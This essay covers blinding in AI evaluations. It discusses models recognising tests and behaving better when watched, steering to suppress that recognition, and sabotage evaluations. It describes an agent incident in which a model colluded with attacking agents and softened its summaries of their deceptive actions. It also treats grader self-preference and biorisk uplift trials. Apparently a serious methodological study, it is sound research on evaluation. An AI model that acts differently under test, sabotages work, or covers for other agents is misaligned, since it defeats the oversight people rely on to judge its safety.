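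Suppose a model shows awareness in 40% of runs. It misbehaves in 10% of those and in 30% of the rest, so the reported rate is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%.

Discarding the aware runs and reporting 30% as the true rate may be wrong, because the runs the model recognised as tests were not a random sample. Suppose all the aware runs came from a crude scenario that gave the model little reason to misbehave, and the others came from a subtle scenario with a strong incentive. The model might have misbehaved in 10% of the first and 30% of the second whether or not it believed it was being tested. Awareness would then have had no effect, and 22% would be the correct rate for that mix of scenarios.

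Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that covert misbehaviour was less common overall when GPT-5 mentioned an alignment test, but that differences between the test environments explained the link.

Silent awareness can make the measured misconduct rate too low. Suppose the model silently recognised the test in a quarter of the runs that looked unaware, or 15% of all runs. If it misbehaved in 10% of those runs, they contribute 1.5 of the 22 percentage points, and the openly aware runs contribute another 4. The remaining 16.5 points come from the 45% of runs in which the model was truly unaware, so its rate there is 16.5/45, or about 37%. But if the model misbehaved in some runs because it thought nothing was real, the rate in real use could be below 22%. Evaluators should therefore publish the rates for aware and unaware runs separately for each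 scenario.

A stronger method is to change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by editing o3's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks in another experiment. This is good evidence that awareness made o3 behave better in those tests. The size of the effect without the editing is less clear, because cutting a remark may also remove other considerations or leave reasoning that the model would never have written. The method also can't remove awareness that the model did not write down.

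### More realistic tests

Some telltale features are easy to remove. One office task in Li and colleagues' collection included the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 did not, reasoning that people also review real work. Evaluators can delete such a sentence, but a model that isn't told what will be graded may do the task differently.

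Evaluators can also make the situation around the task more ordinary. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models that control a robot in a laboratory or kitchen. Each model received an instruction that sounded harmless but would cause damage, such as putting everything that needs to stay cold into a fridge when one item is a *Salmonella* culture. In early versions, models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before it.

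Among the finished benchmark's episodes with visible reasoning, models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 19% of those where they gave a single answer and 6% of those where they controlled the robot step by step. Alt gives no rate for the early versions, so we can't tell how much the innocuous tasks reduced suspicion. Most of the suspicious episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of its suspicious episodes and 39% of its others. The innocuous tasks may also affect behaviour directly, because a model that has just followed two instructions may be more inclined to follow a third.

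### Tests drawn from real use

Evaluators can start from real tasks instead of inventing realistic ones. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks its staff had given its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new ending, while another model simulated the tool responses. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

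Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. OpenAI also had a model compare Astra's simulated endings with the original ones and pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. The simulation was therefore hard to distinguish from real work, but the models may still have recognized it at times.

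On tasks where neither model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. This makes it less likely that openly recognising tests explains the improvement, though recognising them without saying so still could. The monitor also judged misconduct from the written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating information.

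Replaying old conversations also introduces distortions. The new model has to continue work that another model began, and it may respond differently than if it had done the whole task. Removing more of the old conversation may not help. Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages at the end of real sessions, and the original author still influenced the judges' scores. OpenAI also acknowledges, in its description of a similar test of GPT-5.5, that real usage changes over time and that its context is hard to reconstruct.

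Evaluators can avoid the simulation by observing the model in ordinary deployment. OpenAI first allowed only restricted internal use of Astra, and it monitors all of the model's tool use for misconduct. If the model behaves well because it knows about the monitor, the result is still useful as long as the monitor stays in place.

The main disadvantage of using real traffic is that any harm is real. Evaluators can't responsibly give a model a live opportunity to sabotage something important, so they have to wait for misconduct to occur naturally, and it is rare. At the rate OpenAI found in its simulation, about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, an evaluator would need roughly 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Real traffic is therefore good for measuring common carelessness, but evaluators still need invented scenarios for rare and extreme situations, and those scenarios are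 the easiest for a model to recognise.

### Suppressing recognition from inside

If researchers can find the pattern in a model's activations that is associated with recognising a test, they can weaken it while the model runs. This is a form of steering, which means adding or subtracting an activation pattern to change behaviour. Evaluators can then keep an extreme scenario and try to stop the model from recognising it as a test.

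Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research reports that some kinds of misconduct increased. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's notes on the Mythos Preview system card, says that the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

This could mean that Mythos Preview had been refusing harmful requests partly because it suspected a test. But the pattern may also help the model notice when it is being manipulated. The notes describe a request involving an illegal online marketplace. The model refused on ethical grounds, while the output of Anthropic's translation tool described the context as an "adversarial safety evaluation". If suppressing the model's recognition of tests also weakens its recognition of manipulation, the model will look more dangerous in the test than it would be in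 use.

Steering can also break the model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some steering strengths. Pushing activations towards "evaluation" made several models mention tests more often, but pushing them the other way did not consistently reduce these mentions, which were already very rare.

Evaluators can separate these explanations by repeating the test with a random pattern of the same strength. If misconduct rises just as much, the cause is general disruption, not the loss of suspicion. When Nayan and colleagues ran such controls on small models, steering along the awareness pattern changed behaviour but steering along random patterns did not. Evaluators should also check that the steered model still does ordinary tasks normally and recognises a harmful request.

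### Would a model sabotage safety research?

The UK institute's evaluation by Souly and colleagues combined several of these methods, with four models working as research assistants in an AI company. The setting was a sensible choice because a model that secretly sabotaged safety research could weaken the work meant to catch it.

The researchers started with Petri, an open-source auditing tool, and added software that imitates how a company would use a coding agent internally. They varied the motivation for the research, the kind of work, whether the model faced replacement and how much autonomy it had. Varying these conditions is more informative than measuring one overall rate because it can show which circumstances lead to sabotage.

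Souly and colleagues then tested the blinding separately from the models' conduct by checking whether the models could tell this setup's transcripts from those of real deployment. They report that none could do so reliably. Any sabotage evaluation should include a check like this, using the same model and the finished scenarios.

A model that passes this check could still sabotage real sessions selectively. Suppose it recognises one real session in 20 with certainty and guesses about all other sessions. With equal numbers of real and simulated sessions, it would be right about 51% of the time, which looks like chance. But if it sabotaged only the real sessions it was sure of, tests would never catch it. Evaluators should therefore also measure how often a model is right when it is most confident.

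The institute later gave Astra the same kind of research work and again found no unprompted sabotage. But in the institute's simulated hacking challenges, Astra made out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Evaluators therefore can't assume that good conduct in a research scenario will carry over to a different kind of work, or even to a differently worded task.

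### Whether the blinding can last

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should now assume that models are always aware of being tested, and that this materially affects every test based only on inputs and outputs. It thinks models recognise tests because they can reason about their circumstances more generally. That ability is useful for ordinary work, so developers are unlikely to want to remove it. The newest models' better performance on EvalDetectBench supports this view. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention it when it was aware of being tested.

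Other findings are more hopeful. The UK institute's models could not reliably recognise its setup, and OpenAI's simulated endings often passed for real ones. Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size raised detection by only about 0.07 AUROC in open models. Training models to follow instructions mattered more, raising detection by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. If awareness depends heavily on how developers train a model, it need not rise steadily with ability.

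These positions are compatible for ordinary tasks, where evaluators can keep drawing fresh material from real use and check each new model against it. They need to recheck a scenario that worked on last year's model before relying on it. For extreme situations, the pessimists have the stronger case because there are few real examples to copy. Evaluators can depend less on blinding if they also test whether the safeguards around a model would contain it if it misbehaved. O'Brien notes that awareness of being tested is much less central to such tests.

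To address test awareness, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to see a model's full written reasoning and its activations, train it further, and test versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to use steering to suppress awareness if the developer does so in its own tests. Apollo had three days to test Astra, two of them with fast access and visible reasoning, and it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning for comparison. Under those conditions, an evaluator can count how often a model mentions being tested but has little chance of finding out whether recognising the test changed the result.

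Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from this access, but the o3 experiment supports its argument, since nobody could have run it without being able to edit the model's reasoning. Developers have good reason to protect their models from theft, and Apollo suggests isolated testing environments for this. The case for access to activations is weaker because, although outsiders could use probes and steering, for now they often couldn't tell whether a probe was detecting awareness of a test or just the look of a benchmark question.

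## Blinding the people and models that grade the results

In the ganzfeld experiments, receivers usually judged their own sessions. In remote viewing, another kind of telepathy experiment, an outside judge compared each receiver's description with real places, and the papers given to the judge contained clues to the correct answers. An AI evaluator can make the same mistake by giving a grader transcripts that contain such clues.

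### How a judge could find the right place without psi

The physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff ran the best-known remote-viewing experiments at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in the 1970s. One experimenter drove to a randomly chosen place, such as a church or a marina, while the receiver stayed behind with another experimenter and tried to describe it. After a series of sessions, often nine, a judge took the typed transcripts to each place and ranked them by how well they matched it. The judges did very well at pairing transcripts with places, and *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances* presented the work as a study of perception beyond the known senses.

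Two psychologists in New Zealand tried to repeat the experiments and reported that they could not confirm the results (Marks and Kammann, 1978, *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*). Targ and Puthoff would not give them the transcripts, but the main SRI judge, Arthur Hastings, let David Marks see 15 of the 18 from two series, one with Price as the receiver and one with Hammid.

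The transcripts contained clues to the order of the sessions as well as descriptions. Marks (1982) reports in *Remote Viewing Revisited* that four of the six Hammid transcripts he saw were dated. In one Price session, Targ remarked, "Nothing like having 3 successes behind you", so that session was evidently the fourth. Hastings had also received a list of Price's targets in the order they were visited. Puthoff denied this in 1978 and conceded it in 1980, calling it an error.

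With both pieces of information, a judge can pair the first transcript with the first place, the second with the second, and so on, without reading any description. Partial information helps too. A judge who matches six transcripts to six places by guessing will get one right on average. If dates sort the transcripts into three pairs, and the judge knows which two places belong to each pair, a judge who guesses within the pairs will get three right on average.

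Marks tested whether the cues alone were enough to match the transcripts to the places. He gave three people in New Zealand 24 cues from the six Hammid transcripts, with the place lists and map that Hastings had used, but none of the descriptions. A perfect set of rankings would add up to 6 and guessing would average 21. The three scored 8, 8 and 10. Hastings, who had the full transcripts, scored 9.

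One of the New Zealand judges explained that they had used dates and the traveller's name to sort the transcripts into pairs, and had inferred from a mention of the "pumpkin field" that one session came after the visit to the pumpkin patch. The judge got four places right but swapped the other two, misled by the traveller's parting words, "I'll see you in church", which came from the merry-go-round session.

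This does not prove that Hastings used the cues, but his success is no longer evidence of psi if people could match it without seeing the descriptions.

### The argument over the re-judging

Targ and Puthoff replied with a new test by the psychologist Charles Tart, which *Nature* published in 1980. *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments* (Puthoff and Targ, 1979), a draft that includes Tart's letter, describes the test. Tart deleted every remark he thought could indicate the order of the Price sessions, then shuffled the transcripts and the places separately. A new judge visited all nine places and rated how well each transcript matched each place, from 0 to 100. The correct transcript got the highest rating for seven of the nine places, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 attempts.

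Marks and Kammann had already given five edited Price transcripts to two judges, who did no better than chance. Tart suggested that those judges lacked skill or motivation. He had chosen his own judge by testing two candidates on five edited transcripts from another SRI series. He picked the one who matched all five correctly over the one who matched only one.

Judges differ in skill, but this was a risky way to measure it. If any cues survived Tart's editing, the screening would favour candidates who were better at using them. He could have tested the candidates on descriptions by people who had visited the places, which would measure matching skill without assuming that psi exists.

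Other researchers could not check the editing until the transcripts became available in July 1985. Marks and Christopher Scott replied in *Nature* in 1986 that cues remained. In *Investigating the Paranormal*, Marks (1986) also wrote that Tart had not removed all the cues, although Tart had said he did. The leftover cues do not establish how many of the seven matches depended on them. But Tart's result was supposed to show that the judge could succeed without cues, and it cannot show that if some remained.

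SRI's own precautions had failed in a similar way. Puthoff and Targ wrote that they had randomised the target lists in their later experiments and checked the transcripts for cues. Marks found the 24 Hammid cues anyway, and Hastings told him he had received three lists of the Hammid places. One was in random order, but another was close to the order of the visits, and randomising a list does not help if the judge also has an older copy.

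Reading through the material and deleting suspicious remarks is therefore a weak safeguard. In Marks's check, someone tries to work out the answers from everything the grader will receive except the work itself. This is better because it measures what the remaining material reveals.

### What to keep from the grader

Graders should not know which model produced the run they are grading. People expect more from a new flagship than from last year's small model, and may grade its incomplete answers more generously.

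The grader should not know the experimental condition either, such as whether a run had safeguards switched off or the model had an incentive to fail. This is hard when the transcript includes the instructions. One solution is to use two graders. The first sees only the actions and records what happened, for instance that the agent deleted a log. The second then reads the instructions and decides whether the agent was allowed to do it.

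Knowing the threshold matters most when a result is close. Suppose solving 14 of 40 tasks triggers an alarm, and a model has 13 clear successes and one doubtful one. A grader who knows this is deciding whether the model counts as dangerous, when the job was only to judge whether one answer is good enough.

Graders should also work without seeing each other's scores. If three graders each err independently in 10% of cases, the majority will be wrong in only 2.8%. If the second and third copy the first, the majority will be wrong in 10%, and the unanimous verdicts will look more reliable than they are.

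### How the work reveals its author

Some clues that reveal the model or condition are easy to remove. A folder name may include both, a timestamp may match the day the team tested a particular model, and a model's output may include its name or maker. Evaluators can replace file names with random codes, shuffle the runs, remove dates and mask names. Someone who does no grading should keep the list linking the codes to the models.

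Style is harder to hide. Evaluators could have another model paraphrase every answer, but the paraphrase might correct a mistake in a laboratory protocol or introduce one. Even perfect paraphrasing would leave the content, which can also identify the model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same 200 prewritten sentences. The models wrote nothing, so there was no style to recognise. A simple program that compared the choices still identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

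Evaluators should measure how well the blinding worked. After saving each score, the grader guesses which model and condition the run came from and records how confident they are. With 100 runs split equally among four models, random guessing should identify the model correctly about 25 times, with a standard deviation of about 4. A grader who gets 40 right has clearly noticed something that distinguishes the models.

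Graders may correctly guess which model wrote an answer from its quality alone. They may assume that an excellent answer came from the newest model, and often be right without any leak. To check for a leak, evaluators can use Marks's method and ask someone to guess the model from only the file names, formatting and lengths of the answers. They can also show the same answer to different graders under different model labels. If the scores change with the label, knowing the model's identity affects grading.

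### AI graders and their own kind

AI models now do much of the grading, because human experts are slow and expensive. An AI grader can start each case with no memory of the previous one, which makes it easier to blind than a person in some ways. But it may be grading its own work or that of a closely related model.

This bias is hard to measure, since a good model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the answers unnamed and presented in random order.

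On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favored their own answers, including those whose answers the panel ranked among the worst. The bias appeared whether or not the models were given a list of grading criteria. In simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

The true figure for single answers may be higher, because the seven "outside" judges include another model from the author's company. If related models favour each other, the outside average is too high. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges of image-and-text tasks and found that Qwen-based models favoured one another in 9 of 12 pairings. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, since at least nine of 12 coin tosses would come up heads about 7% of the time.

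Chae and colleagues, however, found effectively no self-preference on average when they removed the writing. Their ten models scored sets of story ingredients without being told who had chosen them. Some scored their own sets higher and others scored them lower. The average preference for their own sets was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the harshness of each judge and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

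So the preference in the medical study may come from familiar wording. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges rated more predictable text higher than people did. The model may also grade answers using the same medical assumptions it used to write them, including the wrong ones. That would be worse in a dangerous capability evaluation, because the same error could lead a model to write a faulty laboratory step into a protocol and then mark it correct. Hiding the author's name would not help in either case.

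Labels cause a separate bias. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. The same sets scored about 0.4 points higher when labelled as the judge's own. The label affected all ten judges, while the set's true source had no significant effect.

Real model names have less predictable effects. In the medical study, they reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. *UDA* (2025) reports that names reduce self-preference in large models and increase it in small ones. Chae and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Evaluators should hide names but not expect this to remove the bias.

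The order and length of answers can also sway an AI grader. Some models tend to choose the first or last answer they see, so evaluators should run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat it as undecided if the winner changes. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment in which long answers still scored well after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. An evaluator can easily repeat that test with any grader. The wording of the grading instructions can matter as much, so evaluators should use practice runs to settle the wording and then keep it the same for every model.

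These biases are likely to be worst on difficult tasks. According to Chae and colleagues, one recent analysis attributed roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. Dangerous capability tests often require work at the limit of what models can do, where an AI grader is least able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

In a capability evaluation, a grader that favours its own model's work will make the model look more dangerous than it is, whereas in a sabotage evaluation, a grader that reads the model's actions leniently will make it look safer than it is.

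### A participant reads the evidence

METR had to rely on a compromised grader when it investigated OpenAI's July 2026 security incident. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

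METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

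The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, so METR could check only part of their work. METR warned that its account might be too charitable to the agents in the incident or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

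METR saw no specific sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. During the incident, Sol had cooperated with agents doing things it knew were out of bounds, and METR worried that reading about this might make further collusion more likely.

We can't tell from this how much the shared identity mattered, because most of the attacking agents were copies of a different OpenAI model and Sol might favour the narrator of any transcript. Evaluators could find out by giving Sol similar transcripts from another company's agents and giving a sample of the original transcripts to an unrelated model. They could also slip in a few transcripts with known misconduct and count how often each grader reports it plainly.

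OpenAI might not want to send its unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor's model. But it could run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would keep the transcripts inside the company.

METR's human investigators also depended partly on Sol, which selected passages for them to read. Marks objected to a similar arrangement in a 1979 remote-viewing experiment, where somebody apparently chose one photograph of each place for the judges after the receiver had described it. Whoever selects the evidence can bias the result as easily as the person who scores it, so some of the evidence should be selected at random.

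METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, and this is probably right. METR's detailed list of the analysts' errors also makes the report more useful, because readers know to be careful with the summaries of motive and can be more confident in facts that people checked directly.

### Choosing the graders

Evaluators should use a fixed answer key where the task allows it. A program that checks whether an agent captured the right flag gives the same result whoever wrote the attack. Agents can cheat such checks, though, and many important questions have no key. Graders need judgement to decide whether a protocol would work in a laboratory, or whether a strange edit was sabotage or carelessness. Breaking the judgement into yes-or-no questions makes it easier to check, but Ansari and colleagues cite research in which self-preference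 persisted even when the criteria were fully objective.

For grading that requires judgement, it is practical to have AI graders read every run and people check a sample, which must include runs the AI passed. Suppose the AI flags 50 of 1,000 runs as sabotage. People who review only those 50 can find false alarms but not missed cases. If they also read 100 of the other 950 at random and find no sabotage, the 95% upper limit on the share of sabotage among those 950 is about 3%, or about 28 missed cases. Human reviewers need the same blinding as the AI and should not see its verdict before giving their own.

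The AI grader should come from a different family than the model under test. Evaluators need to check what the grader was built on, because models from different companies can share the same underlying model. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several families. In a panel of eight like theirs, one judge's preference of 1.22 places for its own family would move the average by only about 0.15 places. But models from families not on the panel would not get that advantage, so the fairest rule is to leave out each judge's scores for its own family.

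Using several graders also lets evaluators report how often the graders agree, but that figure can mislead when misconduct is rare. Two graders who each flag 10 of 100 runs will agree on about 82 by chance. They could agree on 88 and still have flagged only four of the same runs. Evaluators should therefore report agreement on the flagged runs separately. Even high agreement does not show that the graders were judging the work. Marks's three New Zealand judges agreed closely because they all had the same cues.

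Graders sometimes need the facts that blinding hides, for instance to decide whether an odd command was normal for a particular harness. They can record a blind score first, then see the full context and record a second score with a reason for any change. Readers can then see whether most of the changes favour one model.

Outsiders should get the full material once the scores are final. When Marks asked for the transcripts in 1979, Puthoff replied that releasing them early would prevent further blind judging. That was a legitimate reason, but he gave no firm date for releasing them, and Marks was still waiting three years later. An evaluator who must keep transcripts private during grading can announce beforehand when grading will end and who may then read them.

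## Blinding and separating the groups in trials with human participants

A model may give expert answers and still be little help to beginners, who may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In an uplift trial, evaluators measure that help directly by comparing how well people with and without AI do a task relevant to harm. They assign people to the groups at random, so that apart from access to AI, the groups differ only by chance.

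Trials with human participants can give very different results from tests of the model alone. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A METR researcher and the research group Active Site then gave o3 and other leading models to 77 novices. These novices completed a set of core laboratory tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

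### Participants always know their group

Participants who work with a chatbot for weeks know they are using one, so a trial can't blind them as a drug trial can with a sugar pill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that AI has no placebo, so participants' expectations may bias the result.

The bias could go either way. People without AI may feel cheated and give up early, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. But they may also work harder to make up for the disadvantage, or people with AI may stop thinking for themselves, either of which makes the model look safer than it is.

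Evaluators can at least look for signs of these effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that the Active Site team regularly asked participants about their effort and frustration, and that the two groups gave similar answers. However, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. The control group may have felt increasingly disadvantaged, but its members did not report trying less.

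Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. This gave the groups similar skills at the start, but it also showed the control group what it would be missing and made its members better at using AI if they did so secretly.

Dropout can also distort the comparison. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 10 would succeed in the control group without AI and 20 in the group with it. If 40 control participants who would have failed get discouraged and leave, and the evaluators count only those who stayed, the control group's success rate becomes 10/60, or about 17%. The gain from AI then appears to be about 3 percentage points instead of 10.

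### When the control group uses AI

People in the control group may use AI anyway. Researchers call this contamination of the control group, which is different from test questions getting into training data. It can happen accidentally, because search engines now show AI-written answers, or deliberately, when participants break the rules.

Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, so the true gain is 10 points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits fully, that group's success rate is

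0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 20% = 12.5%.

The measured gain falls to 7.5 points. The model looks safer than it is because the evaluators count successes that came from AI as successes from the ordinary internet. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any gain of 8 points or more, this model will not get them even though it should.

If a share *c* of the control group uses AI, the measured gain is (1 − *c*) times the true gain. A smaller gain is also harder to distinguish from chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 20%, evaluators need about 200 people in each group. If a quarter of the control group uses AI, the 10% rises to 12.5%, and evaluators need about 375 people in each group.

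### The Active Site trial

Active Site's trial is the largest to have tested novices in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

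The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the control group to 6.9 points in favour of AI. This rules out the gain of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for, but AI could still have doubled the success rate. Far fewer people succeeded than expected, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

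They then pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps within a task follow one another, so a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead.

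Participants worked on laptops and phones supplied by the study. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the control group, including AI answers in search engines, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask for help. Monitoring software recorded what people used.

None of this covered the hours participants spent at home, where the researchers had to rely on a rule against using AI. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI at least once, 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. If all seven had used it, the total would be 11 of 76, or about 14%, far too few to hide a large gain. But participants had a reason to deny breaking the rule, so the true figure could be higher.

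The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models), Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design.

### Trials of written and computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found a much larger effect. They gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

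The result does not contradict Active Site's, because answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing it. The models alone often outscored the people using them, so some participants could have done better by copying the model's answer.

The control group's use of AI is harder to judge here. The researchers told its members to use the search engine's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI answers, and logged every request to the AI models on the study's platform. Those logs would not show chatbot use on a personal phone. Zhang and colleagues argue that most people doing the written tasks had little incentive to cheat, because they were staff working in person for an hourly wage, with no reward for good answers. But they also had little incentive to persist with a hard question without AI, which could have made the gain from AI look larger.

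Ten of the 57 participants alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. This cancels out differences in ability between people, but someone who knows that AI will be available for the next task may put less effort into the current one. The researchers who collected the data could not see the results until they had finished, and they could not see the answers to any questions that were not already public.

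*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several earlier trials on biological risk. In 2024 RAND compared 15 teams with and without AI and found no significant difference. OpenAI tested GPT-4 that year with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit, which was also not significant. Two smaller laboratory pilots followed in 2025. Anthropic's pilot with eight participants found no evidence of uplift, while one with ten participants at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a trend in favour of AI.

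Anthropic also ran a trial in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.70. According to Zhang and colleagues, uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to a stricter safety classification for Opus 4. The framework lists no statistical test for these ratios, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to chance. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), cautions that such a trial may be of limited value if outsiders cannot scrutinise its method.

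More recently, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described trials with PhD-level biologists, who averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was significant, but graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

### Keeping the groups apart

The most reliable way to stop people in the control group from using AI is to watch them work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the report on the Los Alamos pilot, recommends direct observation for safety and data collection. Observation works for a test that lasts an afternoon, but no evaluator can watch people day and night for eight weeks. Supervision also makes the trial less realistic, since a real attacker could work alone for months.

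METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says it occupied four people for more than a year. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each model.

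Logging activity on devices the evaluators supply is cheaper than using supervisors and leaves a record that others can check later. But it reduces participants' privacy and does not cover any other devices. Evaluators should therefore also ask participants about AI use, preferably in a survey where admitting it does not reduce their pay.

AI advice can also reach the control group through other people, such as a friend in the AI group who passes on what the model said. Active Site gave the groups separate rooms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of random assignment to match how people interact, which can mean assigning whole teams or classes. But 60 people in 15 teams provide less information than 60 people working separately, because teammates' results are not independent.

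### Comparing with an older model

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by giving the control group an older model instead of no AI. Participants who already have a chatbot have less reason to look for another. If both models use the same interface and evaluators hide the models' names, participants may not know which one they have, so the trial can be at least partly blind. At the end of the trial, evaluators can ask participants to guess their group to check whether the blinding worked.

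Comparing a new model with an older one measures only what the new model adds. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, 18% with last year's model and 20% with the new one. The new model adds only 2 points, although AI as a whole adds 10. If each new model is compared only with the one before it, a series of small increases could add up to a serious danger even though no single trial shows a large increase. Detecting a 2-point difference would also take about 6,000 people in each group.

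The best design has three groups: one with no AI, one with the older model and one with the new model. METR says adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there, because most of the costs are fixed. But each extra group needs enough people for a meaningful comparison.

A control group without AI is also becoming less typical of how people work. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift trials, who described changes in what ordinary users can already do as one of the difficulties. Evaluators could limit the control group to the online resources of 2023. This would keep the comparison stable from year to year but make it less relevant to what a new release would change.

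### Assessing the work blind

Assessors can be blinded even though participants know their own group. Active Site gave each participant a secret code for labelling samples. Two couriers who knew the group assignments collected the samples but took no part in assessing them or analysing the data. They mixed samples from both groups into batches so that delivery times would not reveal a sample's group. The investigators, the statistician and other staff did not know which participants had AI.

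After the trial, the investigators lowered the pass mark for one task because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. They did not yet know which results came from which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

Graders can identify a participant's group more easily from written work than from a laboratory sample. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. A blinded grader could often guess the group from such differences, so grading against a fixed answer key is safer here too.

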